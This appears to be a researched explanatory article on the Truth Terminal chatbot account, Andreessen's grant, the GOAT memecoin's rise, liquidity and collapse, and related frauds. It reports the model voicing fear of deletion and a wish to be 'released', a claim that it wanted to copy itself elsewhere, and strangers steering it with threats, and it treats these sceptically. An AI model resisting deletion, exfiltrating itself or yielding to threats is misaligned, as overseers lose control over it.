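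The fixation did not show on X straight away. The LessWrong reconstruction found no reference to goats, excrement or the forum 4chan in the account's posts between 17 June and 4 July. On 5 July, Truth Terminal announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a 4chan board, and later that day it made its first references to goats and excrement. Early on 8 July, a user asked it a question containing the words "deep shitposts". About three hours later it replied with its first mention of Goatse, and it kept returning to the subject from then on. (Know Your Meme dates the first mention to 7 July, perhaps because of time zones.)

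The reconstruction treats this as a case of a "sleeper agent", a term from safety experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to hide a behaviour until a particular cue triggers it. The term seems a poor fit because Ayrey had trained the model on text about Goatse, so it could have written about Goatse at any time. A question about shitposts made this more likely in the way that any prompt makes related words more likely. The three quiet weeks are also weak evidence about the model, because the public saw only what Ayrey approved, and Truth Terminal may have been drafting Goatse posts since June.

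Strangers could influence the account by replying to its posts. In his October post, Ayrey wrote that "audience reinforcement" put "evolutionary pressure" on the character. That is, people replied to the posts they enjoyed, some of those replies reached the model, and Ayrey could see what was popular when he chose the next post. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal once posted about a crypto token after someone threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Such a threat can work even if the model feels no fear, because models learn from text in which characters often give in to threats. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the number of crypto messages reaching the model, which changed what it wrote.

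### What needed a person

Truth Terminal could produce text, respond to the messages it was shown, and write descriptions that a separate program turned into pictures. It could also issue commands for whatever tools Ayrey connected to its terminal. In his October summary, Ayrey describes the model as persuading a human to "bootstrap its capabilities"; that person built the tools.

Truth Terminal could not move money. Whoever has a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, controls the wallet, and Ayrey wrote in October 2024 that Truth Terminal's wallet was "managed by me". In his post of 21 October he mentioned "a strong pull towards giving TT the ability to transact on the blockchain", which implies it did not yet have that ability. He thought the ability to transact was the least interesting part of the project. The Daily Dot had found it unclear how the bot was interacting with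 the wallet that received Andreessen's bitcoin, "if at all". The model wrote the post accepting the grant, but a person with a key had to do everything after that.

For now, people also have to sign Truth Terminal's contracts. In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation through which, according to Pirate Wires, the AI can enter into legal contracts "with the help of human custodians". Dodge calls this a step towards legal personhood for the model.

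Pirate Wires also says that the model wanted to get itself onto other computers, but nothing in the known set-up would have let it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and a command that sends short messages to X is not a practical way to move a file that large. Someone with access to the computer would have had to copy it.

### "I don't want to be deleted"

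Ayrey often retells a plea the finished model made in one of their first conversations. When he asked how it felt, it replied that the chat was great and he was fun to talk to, but that it felt "a little bit of a sting in my heart" at the thought that he would probably delete it afterwards. Ayrey told Agnew that the model also produced some "incredibly personalized info-hazards", ideas that harm the person who hears them, and that he expected not to sleep for a week.

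His view of language models as "world simulators", for which the helpful assistant is only one role among many, largely explains both. Truth Terminal's character came from Ayrey's messages, so it is unsurprising that its replies could unsettle Ayrey. The fear of deletion probably came instead from the other half of his chats, where an AI discussed its own consciousness at length, and from Llama's original training, which would have included decades of fiction about machines begging not to be switched off. When a user asks such a character about its feelings, a sad line about deletion is one of the most likely replies.

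In a neater example from the posting log, the model wrote a post about a dream right after the warning that it sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought. The narrator dreams of being a machine-learning model that has the same thoughts again and again while trying to learn the board game Go, then wakes up relieved and "very grateful to be human". The theme came from the instructions a few lines earlier, but a reader on X who saw only the post might have taken it for a glimpse of the machine's inner life.

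The model expressed fear of deletion in one text and said it was glad to be human in another. Because its reports about itself are inconsistent, any single remark is poor evidence of what, if anything, goes on inside it. Ayrey seems to have understood this at the time and decided to play along. In a podcast interview, he said he chose to play "the gullible AI researcher", who talks to a language model and gets manipulated into doing its bidding. In that role, he gave it chatrooms, a way to make images, video games to play and an account on X.

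## How did the account gain an audience, a grant and a coin?

Hardly anyone read the account for its first three weeks. Its first post, on 17 June 2024, had only about 40 likes when Know Your Meme recorded them four months later, after Truth Terminal had become famous. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the account had a few dozen followers before Marc Andreessen came across it.

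Andreessen was an unusual reader for such a small account. He co-founded Netscape, which built the first widely used web browser, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He also sat on the board of Meta, which made the Llama model that Ayrey had fine-tuned. His public replies to Truth Terminal made the account visible to his own much larger audience. Pirate Wires reports that the account had 8,000 followers after its first week online. The article also dates the account's opening to July, so that week was probably the one beginning on 8 July, when Andreessen got involved, rather than the quiet one in June.

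The first sizeable groups to follow Truth Terminal were AI enthusiasts and supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose online movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Walker (2024) reports this in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, a Know Your Meme article published the day after the grant. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* names the same two groups and adds that crypto traders came soon afterwards. The early posts were philosophical musings, jokes and some gossip. On 7 July, according to Blockworks' timeline, Truth Terminal claimed to be sentient and accused Ayrey of having an affair.

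By late October 2024, two weeks after the coin appeared, the account had 113,000 followers, according to Blockworks. A year later it had nearly 250,000, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC article by Walker (2025). These figures don't cover the period between mid-July and the coin's launch, so they can't show how many of the 113,000 came for the jokes and how many for the money.

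### The July exchange

Reports date the grant to 9 or 10 July, depending on where the writer was. The posts' identification numbers resolve the difference, because X encodes the time of posting in each one. Dividing the number by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives the milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010. The LessWrong post *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events* links to most of the important posts, and the numbers in those links give times to the second. The exchange began early on 8 July in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was four hours ahead of New York throughout this period.

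Truth Terminal first mentioned Goatse at 01:15 that morning. At 06:19 Ayrey posted a picture of the model's answer to a question about what it would do with $5 million, and at 07:31 Andreessen reposted this with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". Within about six hours, the account had taken up its lasting subject and caught the attention of its most important reader, and most of its later followers never knew it without Goatse.

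Truth Terminal replied with its plans for the $5 million, and Blockworks quotes the line "i'd also buy marc andreessen". Later that day it posted that it and Andreessen were discussing "buying me and releasing me". International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports the rest of the exchange. The model wrote that it refused to be bought and would rather have a "mandate" that its intentions be respected. Andreessen objected that he thought it had wanted to buy him. The model replied that it had, but that it would now prefer an arrangement that obliged him to release it, or something equally good, as open source. Andreessen suggested a "grant instead of an investment" and asked what it needed.

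The model replied at 10:34 on 9 July with a list of requests. One was for "a cpu to call my own", with "a little more oomph" than its current set-up, which cost about $60 a month. The others were $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings", meaning further adjustments to the model, another $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security "in case I get locked up", and a token of appreciation for its creator.

The two items with prices come to between $30,000 and $45,000. Hardware and some money for Ayrey would bring the total to about $50,000. That was a lot of money for a project whose existing set-up cost $60 a month, enough to keep it running for 69 years.

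The list accompanied a proposal to launch a crypto token. Squiffs quotes the pitch in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Truth Terminal proposed "a token launch with a twist", in which people could buy only if they had engaged with it enough on X. It wrote that this way, only people with a genuine interest in the project "would be able to sabotage me later on down the line".

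Andreessen called the terms "acceptable". He posted his offer of $50,000 at 00:57 on 10 July, a little over 14 hours after the list. It was still the evening of 9 July in the United States, which is why Protos dates the offer to the 9th and International Business Times to the 10th. Truth Terminal posted a bitcoin address, and he sent the money there.

In early July the account had few followers and Andreessen had addressed it by name, so his words were likely to be in the model's input whatever Ayrey did. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the model towards Andreessen, since hundreds of people were pitching things to it. Ayrey may well have done so, because he chose among its replies, but those hundreds of people came later.

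### Who received the money, and what Andreessen checked

Ayrey confirmed in July that he had made the bitcoin wallet, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. Andreessen recalled on his podcast that the model had mistakenly been writing as though it owned a wallet, and that Ayrey then set one up to match. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) is an English translation of a Chinese version of this conversation, so its wording is only a rough guide to what Andreessen said.

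Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was funding a human and that both men were playing up a good story. Andreessen more or less agrees. He said on the podcast that he first thought of sending an investor's term sheet, but that there was nothing to invest in, and that giving money to the bot in practice meant giving it to Ayrey. He took no stake in the project, and in October he described the payment as a "personal" and "unconditional research grant" to Truth Terminal and its creator.

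Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen contacted him privately to find out whether Truth Terminal was truly autonomous, and paid once he was satisfied. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC's request for comment, but he also described checking on the podcast. He said he had suspected that a gifted comedian was writing the posts. After Ayrey sent him many of the model's background chat logs, he concluded that either the model really did write like this or Ayrey was the funniest person in the world and had a lot of time on his hands.

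In ChainCatcher's version, these private messages went on for a few months. The account was only 23 days old when Andreessen made his offer, so the messages can't all have come before the grant unless the two men were in touch before the account opened. The same conversation puts Truth Terminal's time on X at eight or nine months when it had been four, so the durations are not very reliable.

The logs were decent evidence on what seems to have bothered him most, whether a model wrote the text. Faking a huge archive of rambling machine conversation by hand would be a lot of work for a joke, and it is far easier to believe that a model wrote it. But the logs don't show how someone picked the posts that went out, which matters a good deal to whether the account was "truly autonomous". When Ayrey confirmed the grant, he said that the model wrote the posts but that he filtered them for "isms and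 infohazards".

Little is known about how Ayrey spent the money. According to Andreessen, the model negotiated with Ayrey and paid him $1,000 to build a tool for making images. Ayrey had made the wallet, so he was presumably paying himself, based on text in which the model agreed to the payment. Truth Terminal posted about setting up a Discord server and hiring people to help, and several accounts promptly replied asking for work. Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help it create a wallet securely. When Know Your Meme asked about its plans, it said it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about Goatse and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand, and put the chances of this above 50 percent.

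Andreessen's firm later gave Ayrey a grant of its own. In June 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) listed "Andy Ayrey (@truth_terminal)" among eight recipients in the third round of a16z's open-source AI grants. Another was Janus, the X user @repligate who had noticed the recurring themes in the Backrooms. The announcement gives no amounts. It describes Ayrey's work as exploring AI autonomy through "semi-autonomous agents", a more careful phrase than "autonomous chatbot", which the firm's podcast notes had used eight months earlier.

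### Three months of waiting for a token

The idea of launching a token came before the grant, although in those podcast notes Horowitz and Andreessen describe the grant as sparking "Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". The pitch that Andreessen answered already included the token, and by 10 July the model had several times mentioned a token drop or a memecoin connected with Goatse. According to the full headline of Walker's 2024 article, Andreessen gave the money "To Launch A Goatse Memecoin", so its readers knew three months before GOAT existed that a Goatse coin was possible.

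In the same week that Truth Terminal posted about a token launch, it also wrote that it must be protected from "tokenisation" and "commodification". Traders paid more attention to the posts about a launch.

The proposed token would be open only to people who had engaged with the account, so users started "farming" it, Squiffs reports, replying to its posts repeatedly to qualify for any sale. On 5 August the account posted about plans for a token called $TRUTH, but no launch followed and the farming tailed off. During these months, other people pitched their own tokens to the account. None of those pitches led to anything like GOAT, perhaps because they involved adopting a stranger's coin, whereas GOAT took its name from one of the model's own posts.

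By October, the account had an audience of traders who had been told to expect a coin. Any of them could use pump.fun to make one in minutes, and they needed only a name for it.

### 10 October 2024

That evening, European time, Truth Terminal announced "a new species of goatse" and wrote, "I think I'm going to call them Goatseus Maximus". It wrote that the creature would "fulfill the prophecies of the ancient memeers", and that it would keep writing about the creature "until I manifest it into existence". The same day, it also posted an idea for a collection of Goatse NFTs, which are one-off crypto tokens that usually stand for a picture, but it is unclear which post came first.

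The post numbers show when four of the events that followed took place. Two more posts can be dated roughly, using a screenshot and the dates given by different outlets.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October, 20:11 | Truth Terminal posts about Goatseus Maximus |
| Between 20:11 and 21:17 | Someone creates GOAT on pump.fun |
| 21:17 | An X user, chev, replies to Truth Terminal with a link to the coin |
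| 23:16 | Ayrey tells Truth Terminal about the coin |
| 23:28 | Truth Terminal replies and endorses it |
| Probably before 23:56 | Truth Terminal calls Goatseus Maximus "a great meme" |
| 11 October, probably 00:00 to 04:00 | Truth Terminal posts "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" |

The coin was created within 66 minutes of the post that named it, since chev was already linking to it by then. Unchained's figure of "a few hours" is too long. The creator is known only by a wallet address that starts with EZX7c. This person spent less than $2 to make the coin, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024), and the description on pump.fun called it "the first meme created by @Truth_Terminal".

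Several users replied to the model with the coin's contract address and the words "Manifestation complete". Chev told it in a reply to "keep manifesting". The contract address is a long string of characters that identifies a specific token. Traders need it because nobody can reserve a name on pump.fun, and a successful coin soon shares its name with a dozen others.

### Was the endorsement unprompted?

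The Information reports that the bot hyped the coin immediately and "unprompted" by Ayrey. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". But Unchained quotes a message that Ayrey sent to Truth Terminal before the endorsement: "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin." (Degens, short for degenerates, is what reckless crypto traders call themselves.) According to the LessWrong reconstruction, he asked the model whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any.

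Truth Terminal replied 12 minutes and 40 seconds after Ayrey's message, judging by the post numbers. The reply's number is larger by 3,189,046,600,045, which divided by 4,194,304 gives a gap of about 760,328 milliseconds. In the reply, Truth Terminal fully endorsed the coin and encouraged the degens "to go one further and make a goatse metaverse", where it said it would buy a virtual house.

This reply came more than two hours after chev's link, and only after Ayrey had raised the subject himself.

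The only post that might support a weaker version of The Information's claim is the one calling Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off". A screenshot on Know Your Meme shows that someone had replied to it by 7:56 p.m., which is 23:56 UTC if the screenshot uses New York time, so the post could have gone up before or after Ayrey's message. If it came before, his public question did not prompt the model's first praise for the project. The traders would still have contributed to that praise, because the model could only write about the meme taking off if someone had shown it that something was happening.

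Squiffs reports that people who had already bought GOAT coaxed the model into discussing the coin to draw attention to their investment, and CoinDesk describes holders constantly tagging it. CoinDesk also says these messages became part of the model's training data. There is no sign that Ayrey retrained the model that evening, and it didn't need retraining to respond to them, because replies from X were already part of the text it was continuing.

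Truth Terminal's formal statement came last, endorsing the token by its ticker and calling it "a funny meme that has people excited". CoinDesk dates this post to 11 October and Know Your Meme to the 10th. Both are right if it went out between midnight and 04:00 UTC on the 11th, when it was still the evening of the 10th in New York. Ayrey told Walker that before approving the endorsement he had asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and had looked through its possible answers. Traders with money at stake had prompted the model in public, and its operator then prompted it both in public and in private. It is unclear how far his questions steered the result.

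The promotion was hard to stop once it began. "I'm going to use this power to make you all rich," Truth Terminal posted. When some users complained, Ayrey replied that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he asked for was about coins. Shilling is slang for promoting something one stands to gain from. He said he would have to rethink how the model handled mentions, which are messages on X that tag an account.

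### From the endorsement to the headlines

Six days after it was posted, the endorsement had only around 60,000 views and 210 likes, far fewer than Ayrey's announcement of the Backrooms had received. The first buyers were mostly crypto traders who watched the account or pump.fun, and they had pushed the coin's nominal value to about $150 million by the time a much wider public heard of it.

AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an X account that posts warnings about the dangers of AI, had written a thread about the grant in July. On Tuesday 15 October, it reported that Andreessen had sent $50,000 to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had "spawned" a crypto token. According to DL News, the token doubled in value by the end of the day as people who had apparently misread the post told one another that a chatbot had created its own coin.

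Protos called the popular version of the story a "fake news story", and it was right on the central point, since neither Truth Terminal nor Ayrey is known to have made the coin. The popular version kept the grant, the obscene joke and the large number, but left out the anonymous person with the EZX7c wallet.

### Gifts and denials

According to Blockworks, traders also got the model to give out a Solana wallet address. Truth Terminal posted the address on X, and on 12 October the wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT, about 0.19 percent of the total supply. DL News reports that Ayrey appears to have created this wallet as well.

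People often give memecoins to a public figure in the hope that the recipient will promote the coin and raise its value. Ayrey told Walker that this happened with GOAT. But the big transfer arrived a day or more after the endorsement, so it can't have prompted it unless someone had promised the coins beforehand. Smaller gifts may have come sooner. On the day the coin appeared, Ayrey posted that he had no idea what was going on but loved that people were sending him coins based on his "dog", meaning Truth Terminal.

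CoinDesk reports that by 16 October, other groups of traders had sent the wallet hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own memecoins, hoping the model would promote them as it had promoted GOAT. At that point, the model was still promoting only GOAT.

Ayrey denied any part in creating the coin. He wrote on X that Truth Terminal "didn't actually make it" and that someone else had made it and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it". He described himself as "not a crypto person at all", but acknowledged holding some GOAT. On 15 October, as the story spread, Andreessen wrote, "I have nothing to do with the $GOAT memecoin." He added that he had not helped to create it, had no financial interest in it and did not own any.

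The timing of the posts is consistent with both denials, since an hour was enough for any trader watching the account to make a coin, and none of the reports connects the EZX7c wallet to either man. This doesn't prove the denials, because a Solana address has no name attached and either man could have used one. Traders didn't treat Andreessen's statement as bad news. Ansem, a well-known memecoin trader, replied by asking, in apparent disbelief, how Andreessen could have created the first real AI memecoin and not own any of it.

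## What was the coin worth, and who gained or lost?

Four days after its launch, GOAT had a nominal value of about $150 million. On 16 October 2024 it reached $346 million, then fell to around $268 million, according to Unchained. It soon rose again, to $450 million in Blockworks' timeline of the episode. A few days later, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* put it above $800 million, making it the ninth most valuable memecoin. The price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, according to CoinMarketCap's price listing, *Goatseus Maximus*, which gave the 1 billion tokens in circulation a nominal value of $1.36 billion.

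At first the coin fell nearly as fast as it had risen. By 19 December it had dropped to $510 million, and Fortune (2024) called it "old news". It was worth $78.8 million on 4 September 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (GOAT)*, and $13.8 million on 12 August 2026, according to Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*. On 24 November 2026, Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* showed a market capitalisation of $10.15 million and a price of $0.0102, which was more than 99 percent below the peak.

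### Why nobody could have withdrawn a billion dollars

The price of the latest trade sets a coin's market capitalisation, however small that trade was. How much holders could have sold their coins for depended on how much money was available to buy them. On Solana, much of that money sits in liquidity pools, which are shared reserves of two tokens, such as GOAT and SOL, that anyone can trade against automatically. Fortune (2026) explains that the developers of a new coin typically put an established currency into the pool alongside it, so that people can sell the coin as well as buy it. With a pump.fun coin, this money comes from the early buyers, whose SOL moves into the pool when the coin graduates.

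When GOAT's market capitalisation was $268 million, its two main pools held a little over $5.6 million in total, Unchained reported. Such pools normally hold equal values of two tokens, so about half of that was GOAT itself, leaving only about $2.8 million in SOL that sellers could take out.

The pools set prices by the same rule that pump.fun uses for new coins, which keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose, to keep things simple, that GOAT had a single pool containing x dollars' worth of SOL and y tokens of GOAT. The price of one token is then x ÷ y. With x at $2.8 million and y at 10.45 million, that gives $0.268, the price at the time. Someone who sells s tokens raises the amount of GOAT in the pool to y + s. To keep the product the same, the SOL must fall to xy ÷ (y + s), and the seller receives the difference:

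payout = x × s ÷ (y + s)

A holder who sold 2 million tokens would receive about $450,000 ($2.8 million × 2 ÷ 12.45), compared with $536,000 at the quoted price. The sale would also cut the price by 30 percent for everyone else and reduce the market capitalisation by about $79 million.

| GOAT sold at once | Value at the quoted price | Seller receives | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,680 | $2,677 | $0.267 |
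| 2 million | $536,000 | about $450,000 | $0.189 |
| 100 million | $26.8 million | about $2.5 million | $0.0024 |
| Every token outside the pool | $265 million | about $2.8 million | $0.00003 |

An ordinary holder with a few thousand dollars in the coin could have sold at close to the quoted price, but someone with a tenth of the supply would have received only about a tenth of the quoted value. The pool held just $2.8 million in SOL, so if everyone had sold at once, they would have shared at most that amount, about 1 percent of the coin's nominal value.

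The example leaves out fees and other exchanges, and it assumes that nobody buys during the sale, though a sudden drop would have attracted buyers. Unchained reported $120 million of trading in GOAT in 24 hours, more than 20 times the contents of the two pools, so a holder who sold gradually in small lots could have received far more than the amounts in the table. But each sale needed a new buyer to put money in, and only some of the holders could sell this way before the buyers ran out.

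By the same formula, buyers could double the price in this pool by adding about $1.16 million of SOL, which would raise the pool's SOL by a factor of √2. That would add $268 million to the market capitalisation, or about $231 for each dollar spent. When headlines reported that GOAT had gained hundreds of millions of dollars in value, buyers had put in much less.

By November 2026 the pools had shrunk along with the price. Solana Compass gives GOAT's total liquidity as about $523,000, but the same page lists one pool at roughly twice that, so the figure is approximate. Most trading had also moved to perpetual futures, which let people bet on a token's price without owning it. In a 2026 snapshot, when the coin was worth $14.1 million, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* shows 28 times as much trading in these contracts as in GOAT itself.

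### Who held it

In its first weeks, ownership of GOAT was spread fairly widely for a memecoin. The 50 largest wallets held about 30.5 percent of the supply on 16 October, according to Unchained, and Blockworks found that the ten largest held 10.1 percent several days later. By contrast, Unchained noted that ten addresses held more than 97 percent of the token of World Liberty Financial, a crypto project backed by Donald Trump. GOAT's wider ownership made it look less like a scheme in which a few insiders wait to sell to everyone else.

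Ownership of the coin has since become much more concentrated. In November 2026 the top ten wallets held 48 percent and the top 25 held 65.6 percent, according to Solana Compass. Some of these wallets may belong to exchanges that keep coins for thousands of customers, in which case ownership is less concentrated than it looks. It could also be more concentrated, because one person can have many wallets. The second and third largest wallets each held 64.83 million GOAT, with less than two tokens between them, which suggests that a single owner had split a holding in half.

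The number of wallets holding GOAT rose from about 20,000 in the first week to 77,032, even as the price collapsed. This is a poor measure of enthusiasm, since a wallet is counted until its owner sells. The average wallet outside the 25 largest held about $45 worth of GOAT in November 2026.

Truth Terminal's wallet received just over 1.9 million GOAT on 12 October 2024. In a post that IQ.wiki dates to 21 October, Ayrey wrote that he separately held 1.25 million. He said that others had given him the coins, that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and that he had not traded since the excitement began. Some accounts combine the two holdings or attribute one to the wrong owner. Blockworks attributes about 0.3 percent of the supply to Ayrey but explains that this was split between his wallet and the model's, which matches their combined total of about 3.15 million GOAT, or 0.315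 percent.

At the November peak, the model's 1.9 million tokens were worth about $2.6 million on paper, and Ayrey's 1.25 million about $1.7 million. Both holdings were small enough that a careful seller could probably have sold a good part of them for cash. At the 24 November 2026 price, the same holdings would be worth about $19,000 and $13,000.

Much of the rest of the model's supposed fortune was worth less than it appeared. Within two weeks of the launch, its wallet contained over 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard because anyone promoting a coin could send some there, and people watching the wallet would see the name. The largest holding by then was SCOOP. Traders had searched the Infinite Backrooms for more coin ideas and found a passage in which a speaker called Tim wants to launch a token and keep half the supply. They made the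 coin and sent that share to Truth Terminal. The share was nominally worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Selling half of all SCOOP would not have raised anything close to either sum, because under the pool formula each sale lowers the price. Truth Terminal's GOAT alone was worth enough to make it a millionaire for a while, but totals that included SCOOP were greatly inflated.

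### Who controls the model's money

Ayrey had access to the money that led people to call Truth Terminal a millionaire. In October 2024 he wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the model's needs, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he would not change the wallet's holdings until there was a transparent way to make decisions about the money. He said he was not trading his own GOAT either, because he knew too much about how the model worked internally to trade fairly.

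Ayrey had a conflict of interest because he approved the posts of an account that could move GOAT's price, owned some of the coin, and controlled a second wallet with more of it. Even an honest operator would find it hard to show that a post about GOAT was unrelated to those holdings. His promise not to trade addressed the most obvious danger, and anyone could check whether he kept it because the wallets were public.

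Later in the coin's boom, Ayrey moved the model's tokens to new wallets. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reported worries among traders, who tend to see any large transfer by a well-known holder as preparation for a sale. Ayrey repeated that balances would stay public and that there would be no buying or selling before a clear public statement on who governed the wallet. GOAT rose 13 percent that day, to about $0.84, so traders overall were not very alarmed.

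The first big trade came on 21 January 2025. The model's wallet sold some Fartcoin, another memecoin that traders associated with Truth Terminal, and used the proceeds to buy more GOAT, CoinGape reported. The sale came with an understanding that the tokens would not be dumped on the market. Ayrey also said he would donate his personal GOAT when circumstances allowed, but gave no date. GOAT's price rose 16 percent, which CoinGape attributes to both pieces of news. The purchase therefore helped raise the value of the GOAT already in the model's wallet and of Ayrey's own coins.

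In the same month, Ayrey set up the foundation he had promised in October. Unlike a language model, a foundation counts as a person in most legal systems, so it can own a wallet and the rights to a character, hire a lawyer, sign a contract, and sue or be sued. It can also outlast its founder, and its managers have to follow its stated purpose, whereas Ayrey could have spent money in a personal wallet on whatever he liked.

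The foundation doesn't give the model control of the money. The model writes text, and the foundation's human custodians decide whether to treat it as an instruction. They might take its stated wishes very seriously, but if Truth Terminal wrote that it wanted to give everything away and they declined to sign, nothing would happen. Two weeks after GOAT launched, Blockworks wrote that the big change would come if the model could sign transactions itself. A foundation with human signatories is more cautious, and probably sensible for a model that strangers could steer by replying to its posts.

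### Early and late buyers

The best-known winner spent 5 SOL, then worth $727, on about 15 million GOAT around the launch. Four days later, the trader sold 5.7 million of them for about $931,000, according to ForkLog, which cites the blockchain tracker Lookonchain. Lookonchain put the total gain at $2.42 million, or 3,329 times the original stake. More than half of that was the quoted value of tokens the trader had not yet sold.

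The purchase was early but not the first. Under pump.fun's formula, the first person to pay 5 SOL for a new coin gets about 153 million tokens, ten times as many as this trader got. If the trader bought from pump.fun's software, as seems likely from the price, other people had already put in about 70 of the 85 SOL that the coin needed to graduate. A buyer could pay nearly twelve times the starting price and still multiply their money by thousands, because almost all of the rise came afterwards.

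Another trader turned $58,000 into $7.5 million, according to CoinGape's *Crypto Trader Makes $7M Profit With GOAT, Smart Money or Insider Trading?*. The profit alone doesn't show whether the trader had inside information. Thousands of people were buying memecoins every day, so a few were bound to have bought this one early and in large amounts. An insider's trades would have looked the same on the blockchain, which records wallets and amounts but not what their owners knew.

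Later buyers' gains or losses depended almost entirely on when they sold. Someone who put $1,000 into GOAT at $0.268, in its first week, got about 3,700 tokens. These were worth about $5,070 at the peak a month later and $38 in late November 2026. Someone who put in $1,000 at the peak would have had $7.50 left by then.

Some people bought because of the false version of the story. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, had recently cut back on memecoins. According to DL News, he wrote that he "immediately aped in" (bought quickly without much research) when he heard that an AI had started a religion and its own coin. A misinformed memecoin buyer can still make money if other people later hear the same story and believe it.

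*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto projects built around AI agents, provides the best evidence on how traders in general fared. It calculated the profit or loss of every wallet it could match to each project. For Truth Terminal, 35.8 percent of wallets made money, the highest share of any project in the study; the lowest was 4.3 percent. The remaining wallets, nearly two thirds, lost money or exactly broke even.

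The gains were also very unequal. The top 1 percent of Truth Terminal's profitable wallets made 78.0 percent of the profits, so the average wallet in that group made about 350 times as much as the average profitable wallet outside it. Across all the projects, the top 2,590 wallets made $1.81 billion, or roughly $700,000 each, while the other 256,000 or so profitable wallets averaged about $1,600. For every project, the median wallet lost money or made almost nothing.

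Wallets don't correspond exactly to people, and people who traded through an ordinary exchange don't have their own blockchain wallets. These traders may well have done worse than the study's figures, since exchanges tend to list a coin after its price has already risen.

Most traders probably did not profit from GOAT. The coin earns no income, so a trader can only take out money that another trader put in. Nearly everyone can be ahead on paper while the price is high, but when people sell, they can't withdraw more in total than others have paid. Fees leave traders as a group with a small loss. Pump.fun charges 1 percent on each trade, according to *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026), so a coin has to rise by about 2 percent before someone who buys and sells there breaks even.

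Ayrey's clearest gains came from outside the coin. He received the original $50,000, a later grant from Andreessen's firm, and investment in his company, Upward Spiral. People who bought GOAT got no share in that company or in anything else he might build with the attention.

### The hack

On 29 October 2024, less than three weeks after GOAT appeared, Ayrey's personal X account announced a token called Infinite Backrooms, or IB, with a picture that contained its contract address. The post came from hackers who had taken over the account through a SIM swap, according to Invezz (2024). In a SIM swap, criminals get the phone company to move a victim's number to their own SIM card so that they receive the text messages used to reset passwords.

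The token was well chosen, because Ayrey had made the Infinite Backrooms and traders had been searching its logs for coins. The wallet that created IB had bought 124.6 million tokens for $38,400 at the start. After the post, the coin's market capitalisation jumped to $25 million, and within 45 minutes the same wallet had sold everything for a profit of more than $600,000. If IB had the usual supply of 1 billion, those tokens were nominally worth $3.1 million at the peak, so even the people who controlled the timing got only about a fifth of the quoted value. The people who bought the tokens were left with a coin that had no further purpose.

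In late November the blockchain investigator ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player of being behind this theft and several like it. The alleged scheme took about $3.5 million in all through hacked accounts, including those of McDonald's and the singer Usher, according to Qureshi's *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug-Pulls*. ZachXBT also claimed that the player had gambled the money away. These are one investigator's allegations, not court findings.

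The theft shows that an apparent endorsement from Ayrey was enough to attract traders. A single post from his account, not from @truth_terminal, drew a crowd to IB within minutes, though no language model had endorsed the token.

### How most pump.fun coins end

Even after falling 99 percent, GOAT did better than most pump.fun coins, which never rise at all. During GOAT's boom, between October and December 2024, the daily share of new coins that graduated to an ordinary exchange stayed below 2 percent, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon*. In September 2025 the share was lower, at about one in 150.

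Such rates can be unreliable. Kamat (2026), in *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun*, notes that people often compile them using a separate program that repeatedly checks a list of 50 coins on the site and records what it shows. The program can easily miss coins or record the wrong time. Both *The Memecoin Phenomenon* and Marino and colleagues used blockchain transactions instead, so this problem shouldn't affect their results much.

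In May 2025, Solidus Labs, a company that monitors crypto markets for risk, reported that almost 99 percent of pump.fun coins were rug pulls or pump-and-dumps, in which promoters talk up a price to sell at the top. The median rug pull on Raydium, the exchange where GOAT's main pools were, involved just $2,800, according to Jakobson's *'Alarming' 99% of Memecoin Launches on PumpFun are Pump-and-Dumps or Rug Pulls*. Benzinga's *98% Of Pump.fun Tokens Are Frauds* reports that pump.fun denied the findings.

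The 99 percent figure probably overstates the fraud. ForkLog gives a more exact figure of 98.6 percent and reports that only 97,000 of the more than 7 million coins launched by January 2025 still had at least $1,000 of liquidity. Those 97,000 are about 1.4 percent of 7 million, which leaves 98.6 percent. The match suggests that Solidus counted almost every coin with less than $1,000 of liquidity as a fraud. The figures are good evidence that nearly all coins fail and weaker evidence of why. Many of the failed coins must have been frauds, but someone who spends two dollars launching a coin that nobody else buys has not defrauded anyone.

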